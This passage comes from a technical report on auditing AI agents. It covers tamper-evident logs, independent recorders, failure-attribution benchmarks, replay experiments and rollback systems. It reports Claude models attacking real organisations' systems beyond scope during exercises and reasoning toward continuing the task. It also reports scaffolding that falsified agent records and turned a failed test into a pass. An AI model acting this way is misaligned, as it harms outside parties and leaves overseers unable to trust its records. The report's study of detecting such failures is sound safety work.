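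The protections added little time. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with all of them and 20 with plain logging. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. If one event is logged each second, the keeper could still change up to 100 seconds of entries before they are anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient.

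### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a single entry against the end of a hash chain means recalculating every later link. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. If L₁ to L₄ are the hashes of the four entries in the table, the tree is:

N₁₂ = SHA-256(L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₃₄ = SHA-256(L₃ ‖ L₄)

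Root = SHA-256(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies the entry with L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, then combines that with N₁₂ and compares the result with the anchored root. The supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, which needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels, so its proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, while the whole log would be about 1 GB if each entry were 1 KB. The customer whose parcel went missing could check the entry about that parcel without seeing anyone else's.

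Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a hash tree for logs whose keeper is not trusted. Auditors demand proof that an event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. Without the second proof, the keeper could rewrite the log and issue valid inclusion proofs from the new tree. In their benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 new events per second and more than 8,000 audits per second. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 design for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses inclusion proofs in the same way. The proofs expose tampering only if someone requests and checks them.

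### What a valid log does not prove

All these methods detect only changes made after an entry was written, and the strongest versions detect only changes made after it was anchored. If the retailer anchors its log at midnight, it can delete the clerk's 09:30 report at any time before then and still present a valid log. A log can also be false or incomplete from the start. Auditors therefore need to distinguish a log's integrity (nobody has changed it), its truth (the entries match what happened) and its completeness (every relevant event has an entry).

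Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a log can pass an integrity check and still be false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider's scaffolding falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. A later section on investigations covers a real incident that also involved falsified transcripts.

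Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log's integrity cannot establish its completeness. In one possible history, an agent sends and logs two emails, both with a person's approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any anchored hashes are identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only those records must reach the same verdict in both. If it confirms that every email had approval, it is wrong in the second history.

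Logs can also omit events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several in one reply, the scaffolding rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, and those records still looked complete.

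Reviewers often can't tell from reading a record whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked reviewers whether anyone had altered them. The best model reviewer flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

### Recording at independent points

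The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its scaffolding can write to. Dai and colleagues put one outside recorder between the agent and the model, and another where the agent starts programs and changes files. They then compared the agent's own record with the outside one to find omissions, which appear only in the outside record, and inventions or alterations, which appear only in the agent's. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on long jobs.

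A single outside recorder can record false information. In another test, the scaffolding changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model, so the log of model traffic contained the false result. The operating system had recorded the test program's error code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

The retailer would need a similar arrangement. A recorder on the network could capture the agent's exchanges with the model on 1 March, but it would miss the nightly script, which runs without a model. The operating system's log shows when the script ran, and the database can record each change it receives. Suppose the script's own log lists 1,960 changed records and the database log lists 2,000. The 40 extra changes might be merges the script failed to log, or changes made by another program using the same account. The auditor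 should also check for merges in the script's log that never reached the database.

Numbering the entries makes some missing entries easier to spot. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service, separate from the agent's machine, that decides whether each tool call may proceed and adds a numbered row to a hash chain. If row 58 is followed by row 60, the check reports a gap. An action that bypasses the service never gets a number, so the auditor still has to compare the rows with a record from the receiving system to find it.

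A discrepancy between logs does not always show who caused it. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log is valid and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. A person may have used the same account to send the fourth, and the gateway would need to record which program sent each message to settle this. A confirmation in the agent's own chat window is weaker evidence of approval than one recorded by a separate server that issues permissions. If that server's log is complete, a single email without an approval disproves the claim that all were approved, while confirming the claim requires matching every email to an approval.

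Separate records also need separate owners, since an administrator who can edit both can make them match. The model provider's copy is useful because the customer cannot change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their own record exactly. But when they examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, they found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

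### Two recent designs for agents

NovaFabric, the open-source recorder, combines several of these protections in an optional seal. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October 2026 report on version 0.107 describes the seal as a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in a Merkle log. The report labels the basic seal "works today", but the project is in beta and its file format may still change.

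A successful check of the seal proves that the signer held a key, but the verifier needs other evidence to connect that key to a person or company. The timestamp is trustworthy only if the verifier supplies the certificate of a timestamping authority they trust. NovaFabric also has a separate ledger meant to be anchored externally, but so far it writes only a local anchor, so no independent party holds a copy.

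NovaFabric has a more basic weakness in its usual setup, where it inserts recording code into the agent's program and the agent can write to the folder that holds the record. The seal can show that nobody changed the record after sealing, but a faulty or malicious program could have falsified it before then. NovaFabric also offers proxies that sit between the agent and its model or tools, which come closer to the independent recorder that Dai and colleagues tested.

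The measured overhead is about 4.56 seconds per run, plus 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds for each recorded call. In a run with 40 calls, the calls add only about 0.02 seconds, but at 10,000 runs a day the fixed overhead would add up to almost 13 hours of computing time. An optional faster mode reduces this fixed overhead considerably. These are the project's own measurements, and the report contains no experiment on whether the records help auditors.

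A common format would let auditors use the same tools to check logs from different companies. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft, dated 19 August 2026, is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Each log entry contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous entry. The draft also fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers before hashing, because otherwise two programs could compute different hashes from the same data.

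Signatures and outside timestamps are optional in the draft. When an agent has an identity certified by an authority, the draft recommends that a separate component write its log. It also recommends keeping two copies, one for everyday searches and one that allows only additions and is controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. Comparing the copies regularly would reveal any differences. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter entries, but that is doubtful if the same company runs both the component and the agent.

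For high-risk systems, the draft requires a log entry before any action that changes outside data, and recommends another afterwards with the result. The first entry could show that the retailer's approval check happened before the merge. But the label "before" is a field in the log, and a faulty recorder could write it after the merge. An outside timestamp earlier than the database's own record of the merge would be much better evidence.

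The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log, which stores their hashes instead. This protects privacy, but an auditor cannot read the wiki page or the agent's script from a hash. The retailer would have to keep the full texts separately and link them to the log.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

European data protection law can require the retailer to erase a customer's data on request. If the retailer deleted entry 3 from the table, entry 4 would no longer match the entry before it. In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces the deleted entry, records the deletion and keeps the original entry's hash. The checking program compares the next entry with that hash instead of the tombstone's own.

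This repair weakens the chain because nothing after the tombstone depends on its text. Someone could change the stated reason for the deletion without breaking a later link. They could even alter entry 2 and update the tombstone's link to it, and entry 4 would still pass. The draft's closing entry contains a hash of all the links in the session, which could expose the change, but the draft's list of required checks does not include this hash.

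A better approach is to keep personal data outside the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers a digest (a hash) of the sensitive content, and the encrypted content is stored in a separate column. When the retention period ends, the system can clear that column, keep the row and add an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid because the data it covers has not changed.

Even a hash can reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under an hour to find a match. The retailer can prevent this by hashing each number with a long random value, then erasing both.

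Data in backups or write-once storage is harder to remove. AWS advises companies to remove personal data before a log reaches storage, but then the auditor cannot see it either. Another option is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying one event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. They caution that whether destroying keys satisfies European law depends on the jurisdiction and on what other data remains.

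NovaFabric has an experimental version that uses a separate key for each person. It covers only the person's identifier and the personal data that the software detected, and only in records made with the option switched on. Erasure can also conflict with an audit, because an engineer separating two customers' merged records may need data that one of them wants deleted. A legal hold suspends deletion in such cases. NovaFabric currently blocks all erasure requests while any hold is active, so an investigation into one customer's record would delay everyone else's requests.

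## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure from its record

Even when a record is complete and unaltered, someone has to read it to find the mistake. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and they usually reduce it to identifying which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives the common definition of the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success.

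Suppose the retailer's agent opened the wiki page at step 4, wrote the merge script at step 9 and wrote the tests at step 12. If the script had allowed for offices and families who share a number, the merges would have been correct, so step 9 is the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the retailer had a separate checking agent to catch bad rules, and it passed the script's rule at step 12, this definition would put the failure at step 12. Both answers are defensible, so scores on this task depend partly on the definition.

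### The first benchmarks

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for the task, Who&When, in 2025. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the first decisive error. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the agents had to answer questions that required browsing websites, reading files or writing code. The logs average nine steps in 126 of the runs and 29 in the other 58. Early results were poor, and *AgenTracer* (2025) put the accuracy of the leading reasoning models at generally below 10%.

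Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, released a second benchmark the same year, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators with software debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 logs. Each log took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of error 18% of the time on information-search logs and 5% on coding logs. Length was part of the problem, because the coding logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them whole.

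*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 143 of the TRAIL logs. GPT-4o never picked the exact step, while simply guessing the middle step every time would have been right on 10% of the search logs and 3% of the coding logs.

### Results from 2026

A random guess has a 2% chance of picking the decisive step in a 50-step log. Newer models do much better than that on Who&When, but they still miss about half of the decisive steps in short logs and more in long ones. Among the models tested in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones.

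| Logs | Origin of the errors | Step accuracy in 2026 | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | Agents' own mistakes | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | About 11% |
| Who&When, long | Agents' own mistakes | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) | About 3% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' own mistakes | 33% (an agent that can rerun the system) | 9% |
| Who&When Pro | Researchers inserted them | 88.5% (a trained ranking program) | 31% |

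The Who&When percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so 39% is probably 11 correct answers out of 28. Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step. Claude Opus 5 identified the agent in 82% of the long logs and the step in 36%.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that, unlike Who&When, includes the full input to every step. They judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. When they removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own logs, the step accuracy of one method fell from 30% to 17%. This experiment directly supports storing the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

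Human experts are better at the task, but they also disagree. Working independently at first, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If only exact matches counted, 0.64 means that two experts chose the same step about two-thirds of the time. A method that scored 100% would therefore match a consensus that the experts reached only after discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead scores models against the combined judgements of several annotators, including their reasons and what the agent should have done.

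People agree much more closely on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), annotators judged whether a coding run failed because of the agent or because of a defective task, and their agreement was 0.93. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.83. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

Long coding runs remain the hardest to diagnose. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) accepted an answer if it was the labelled step or one of the three before it. Even with that allowance, six models from 2026 scored between 13% and 23% on runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

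### Inserted errors and real ones

The 88.5% in the table comes from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which is a very different kind of test. It produced each of its 12,326 failed runs by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure. The labels are therefore much more trustworthy than an annotator's opinion.

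But inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. It scored 88.5% on these logs but only 27% on TraceElephant. When they hid the task and masked the content words, it still found 87% of the inserted errors, so its success on them hardly depended on information about what the agents were doing. On logs from agent software absent from its training data, its overall accuracy was 49%, the same as always choosing the last step.

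A retailer should therefore expect results closer to 27% than to 88% from such a tool. It could still save time if an auditor read its first three choices before the rest of the log. On 126 of the Who&When logs, the labelled step was the program's first choice 37% of the time and among its first three choices 78% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues found signs that a model's internal activations contain more information about errors than its written answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier located the failing step in 48% of the short Who&When logs, while the model's written answers were right in at most 14%. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier had labelled examples to learn from, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap.

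### Ways of reading a log

The simplest method gives a model the whole log at once and asks for the decisive step. In step-by-step judgement, the model sees the log grow one entry at a time and decides after each whether the error has occurred. It has less to read at first but must judge each step without knowing what followed. In binary search, the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half and chooses again until one step remains. A 50-step log needs about six such choices, and after one wrong choice the search can no longer find the error. If each choice were right 90% of the time, all six would be right only 53% of the time.

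Chen and colleagues compared these methods on TraceElephant, giving each one the task's correct answer. Reading the whole log at once found the right step in 28% of logs, step-by-step judgement in 17% and binary search in 13%. An agent that could search the log and open the parts it needed found the right step in 30%, or 26% without the correct answer, which an auditor often lacks.

Giving the investigating agent more time also helps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an agent that examines a log over several sessions, looking for different kinds of error. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it located errors in TRAIL's information-search logs with an accuracy 18 percentage points above the best method that read each log in one or two passes, but it cost two to three times as much.

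### Changing a step and running on

A finished log can show that an error came before the failure, but not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that sorted agent failures into 14 types and found that one of them, poor checking of results, was also common in successful runs. Finding poor checking in a failed run therefore does not by itself explain the failure.

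Intervention tests the cause directly:

1. The auditor picks a suspect step, usually by reading the log.
2. The auditor restores the agent's context and its environment to their state just before that step.
3. The auditor changes one thing, such as the text of the wiki page.
4. The agent runs on from there many times, and the auditor counts the failures.
5. The auditor repeats the runs with nothing changed, and compares the two rates.

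If the unchanged run would have succeeded half the time anyway, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several useful changes an auditor can make to the recorded history. The auditor can repair an earlier error, insert one that never happened, or replace the history with harmless text of the same length. This replacement separates the effect of the log's content from the effect of its length. The auditor can also keep the words and change their apparent source. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

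Few researchers restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, and one model found one paper that did this while the other found three. The gain from intervention is also modest so far. When Chen and colleagues let their investigating agent rerun the system to test its hypotheses, step accuracy rose from 30% to 33%, or about seven more correct answers in 220.

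### Anthropic's resampling experiments

Anthropic applied intervention to real incidents in an assessment it published in September 2026. Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. On 30 July the company had said that the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the chain of thought, in which two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

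To test it, Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts at chosen points and ran the same models on from there. Another model graded the results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a harmful software package | Added signs in a tool's output that the system was real | The model noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
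| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | No run published the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped at once if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and none without it |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
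| Internal research model, same point | Replaced the company's name with a fictitious one | None stopped |
| Internal research model, same point | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | All stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company's website | None | 69% acted against the site |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Added a registration record showing an established business | 67% acted against the site |
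| Opus 4.7, same point | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% acted against the site, nearly all of them only reading from it |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Added a user's note prohibiting access | None acted against the site |

The results differ by model, and some contradict the obvious reading of the original transcripts. The internal research model appeared to have behaved responsibly in the end, but the reruns suggest that it stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was real, but evidence about permission changed its behaviour.

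When the edits gave Mythos 5 signs of reality strong enough to change its reasoning about its situation, it did not act more cautiously, as it should have if a belief in the simulation had been driving its actions. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access.

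The model's answers were also inconsistent. When it said there was some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the statement back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic had relied on the model's own statements, and concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let the task continue.

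The company also did not establish that the model knew it was attacking real systems. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading, and it calls its analysis of the model's internal activations inconclusive. The outright statement about the public internet did stop the original plan, which suggests that the model's view of its situation affected its actions once the evidence was unambiguous. For an auditor, a sincere-sounding explanation in a transcript is therefore a hypothesis to test, even when the model repeats it hundreds of times.

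### What resampling needs

Resampling requires the same model that produced the failure. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, using both Mythos 5 and several other models. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. An auditor whose provider had replaced Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 5 would have concluded that the incident was very unlikely.

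It also requires the exact context, in the right order. The scope reminder lost more than half its effect when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Using a summary of the transcript, or a copy with a few entries missing, could easily change the rate as much as the edit the auditor wants to test.

The environment is often the hardest part to restore. Anthropic could not recreate the internet as it had been during the incidents, so for runs of several turns it had another Claude model invent the tools' replies. It warns that the invented replies may have led to unrepresentative behaviour. Even a small simulated environment can be restored incorrectly without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each and continued them with a fixed program instead of a model. The copies agreed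 with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved state omitted the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Neither comparing the copies with one another nor checking the final result, which was the same throughout, would have exposed the fault. They therefore recommend that anyone reporting a replay experiment also measure how often an unedited restored run matches the original.

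The number of runs limits what an auditor can conclude. If a fraction *p* of *n* independent runs fail, the standard error of that rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 40 of 50 runs fail, the rate is 80% and its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Anthropic's percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 runs of each version of the transcript. The fall from 69% to 23% after the banner is about five times its standard error of 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The registration record changed the rate by only 2 points, or one run, but with so few runs, a true change of 15 points in either direction is still possible. More runs would narrow that range for this transcript but would not show how the model behaves in others.

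### Proximate and root causes

Correcting a step can prevent a failure even if that step isn't the root cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's errors of understanding or judgement as the immediate causes of an incident, and trace them back to the training, design, instructions and information that produced them. In the customer case, correcting step 9 would have saved the 412 records, but the wiki page would still be wrong, and the next agent to read it could write the same script.

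An auditor using the one-step definition can also fail to find any cause. Suppose the agent had read the faulty rule both on the wiki page and in an old note in its memory. Correcting either alone might change nothing, because the other would be enough to produce the script. The auditor would have to correct both together to see their effect.

Benchmarks rarely test for causes outside the run, since every log contains a faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs for one of its tests and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The exclusion was sensible for the paper's purpose, but a method that is never given such cases may learn to blame an agent for every failure.

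Several changes would probably have prevented the harm in the Anthropic incidents. The company names the configuration error as the proximate cause and says that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The instructions also never stated which systems were in scope, and the experiments with reminders and notes suggest that a clear limit would have helped. These interventions show which repairs work, but they do not explain why the models were so ready to continue.

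That explanation may lie in training, which editing a transcript cannot examine. Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning and found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and about 2% of its later ones, so training did not seem to be encouraging it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. As a stronger test, it trained another version from the same midpoint, with more exercises that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

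Anthropic had left early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. The omission probably contributed to the behaviour, though the older exercises were fewer and less varied than those in the new test. Only a developer with a copy of the model saved midway through training, and the means to resume training, could have run this experiment.

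## Experiments on returning a system to an earlier state

A saved state lets an auditor test what caused a failure and gives engineers an earlier point to return to. How much they can undo depends on what the agent has already changed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context from the state of the world. The context is the text and information the agent works from, and software can always cut it back to an earlier point. The state of the world is everything the agent has changed outside itself. Cutting back the context does not reverse those changes, so an email remains sent even if it is deleted from the transcript.

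### Four kinds of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world. The examples come from the customer case.

| Kind of action | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | The world is the same afterwards | Reading the wiki page |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Saving a script, or merging two records after copying both |
| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending a parcel to the wrong household |
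| Irreversible | Nothing makes it good at a reasonable cost | Merging two records without keeping copies |

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on preparation. The table lists the same merge in two rows, which differ only in whether someone saved the earlier records before merging.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model or planner cannot remove the need to compensate for an action the agent has already taken. This follows directly from their definitions, but in practice it means developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

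They also propose a rule for how far an agent should go back when a user changes the instructions partway through a job. The agent should return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. Returning to a later point would leave the conflict in place, and returning to an earlier one would discard good work. In tests on simulated jobs such as planning an event, agents that followed the rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for agents that started again. A model rated the results about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But runs that followed the rule used more tokens, about 137,000 each compared with about 117,000 for restarts.

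The rule assumes that a rollback affects only one agent's actions. Restoring a shared database to the point before the first bad merge would also discard everyone else's work since then.

### Write-ahead logs and sagas

Database engineers worked on these problems long before agents existed. Many databases keep a write-ahead log, in which they record each change in permanent storage before changing the data itself. The record commonly includes the old and new values. Changes that must either all take effect or not take effect at all are grouped into a transaction. Suppose the computer crashes while moving $50 between two accounts, after subtracting the money from one and before adding it to the other. When it restarts, the database uses the log to repeat any completed transactions whose changes had not reached the data and to undo the incomplete one.

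The database can also bring an old backup up to date by restoring it and replaying the logged changes up to a chosen moment. But the log doesn't record whether a transaction was correct. The retailer's wrong merges all finished normally, so the database would replay them along with the orders.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas in 1987 as a way to handle long jobs, which would block other users if the database treated each one as a single transaction. A saga divides the job into short transactions T₁, …, Tₙ and gives each one a compensating transaction C₁, …, Cₙ. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. For example, if a travel agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling may not restore the earlier state exactly, because the airline may keep a fee and another traveller may have found the hotel full in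 the meantime. Zhai and colleagues' categories draw on this work.

### Repairing the customer records

If the retailer restored its 1 March backup, engineers would have to put back the 8,300 later orders. Ordinary log replay would not work because the merges are mixed in with the orders. The engineers would need to extract the orders and enter them again without charging anyone's card or sending a second confirmation.

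Alternatively, the engineers could reverse only the 412 wrong merges in the live database. They could restore the 1 March backup on a separate machine and copy clean records from it. For each affected customer, they would put back the earlier record, keep any genuine later change, such as a new address entered on 6 March, and assign later orders to the right person. Only about 57 orders are likely to need this attention, so this is the better repair if the company can identify all the bad merges. If it can't, restoring the whole database from the backup and re-entering the orders may be safer.

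Neither repair can bring back a letter that has been delivered. The retailer can send a correction or a replacement parcel, but the wrong household has already seen another customer's name and purchases.

The type of backup also matters. The agent scheduled its script at 14:12 on 1 March, so a copy of the whole machine made that evening would include the schedule, and restoring that copy would start the merges again the same night.

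### Three levels of checkpoint

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found that the systems' checkpoints work at three levels.

| Level | What it saves | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Conversation, progress through the job, intermediate results | LangGraph, CrewAI | Project files and running programs |
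| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
| Operating system or virtual machine | Files, memory and running programs in the agent's environment | E2B, DeltaBox | Any part of the agent's own state that is stored elsewhere |

All three levels exclude external services such as mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases. If the retailer's customer database runs on another server, even a perfect copy of the agent's machine would not restore its records.

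By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 checkpoints for each project. A user could not restore a data file above the size limit from these checkpoints.

A restored system can also combine parts that never existed together. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the history may still record that the tests passed, even though they passed on a later version of the files. Wu and colleagues ran 347 recorded benchmark tasks on five systems and found that recovery failures, including such mismatches, were common.

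### Rollback systems and their results

Some research systems try to close these gaps. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores files and running programs together in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can also reverse changes in a remote database. Other systems focus on what the agent should remember after a restoration. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the project files and the agent's context but keeps a note about the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer that decides when to go back and how far.

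| Test | Environment | Baseline | With rollback system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, time to restore | Replayed bug-fixing runs | 425 ms (E2B) | 1.9 ms |
| Planarian, Mario score | Video game | Same agent without saved states | 15 times higher |
| Planarian, Flappy Bird and Minecraft scores | Video games, with a simplified Minecraft | Same agent without saved states | 1.4 times higher in each |
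| Planarian, added running time | Replayed administration and software configuration runs | 20% and 59% with full snapshots | 1% and under 3% |
| AgentRewind, 82 engineering jobs | Real software in test workspaces | 62.2% solved | 87.8% solved |
| AgentRewind, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Real software in test workspaces | 78.7% solved | 83.1% solved |
| Yu and colleagues, ALFWorld | Simulated household | 85.8% solved | 94.0% solved |
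| Yu and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Simulated science experiments | 67.9% solved | 76.8% solved |
| Yu and colleagues, GAIA | Questions that require tools | 34.9% solved | 37.5% solved |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top for new changes, so it can restore earlier files by switching layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy that shares unchanged memory with the original. Dong and colleagues replayed searches in which an agent tried a fix, tested it and went back to try another, with about 28 restores per search. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of the running time, compared with 39–51% for the alternatives. They measured speed and consistency but did not test whether agents fixed more bugs.

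Planarian's claim of up to 15 times better task quality is based on the Mario score alone. Part of the gain may not come from rollback, because taking snapshots changes the timing of the game. A version that took snapshots but could not roll back also beat the baseline, though it scored less than the full system. The low overhead was measured in separate experiments on replayed work, including 50 database tasks on which Planarian added 3% to the running time.

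In those database tasks, Planarian saved the old rows, made the change and recorded which rows it had affected, all in one transaction. To restore the earlier state, it undid the changes in reverse order. It rejects any request it cannot reverse. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which is not true of the retailer's database. Restoring a customer's row to its 3 March state would erase the new address from 6 March.

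AgentRewind's engineering jobs each had between 5 and 12 requirements, and after each failed submission a checking program told the agent about the first one it had not met. The agent could then choose an earlier checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using GPT-5.4 throughout:

| Version | Jobs solved |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
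| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Removing the failed steps from the agent's context but leaving their effects in the files gave worse results than no rollback. The agent was left with a history that no longer matched its files. Restoring both the context and the files without a note also gave worse results than no rollback, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

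Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each one from the same point with and without rollback. The agents rescued 30% of the runs with rollback and 8% without it. AgentRewind restores only the files in the project folder, and it relied on the checking program to show that a run was stuck. The retailer had no such program, and its tests passed.

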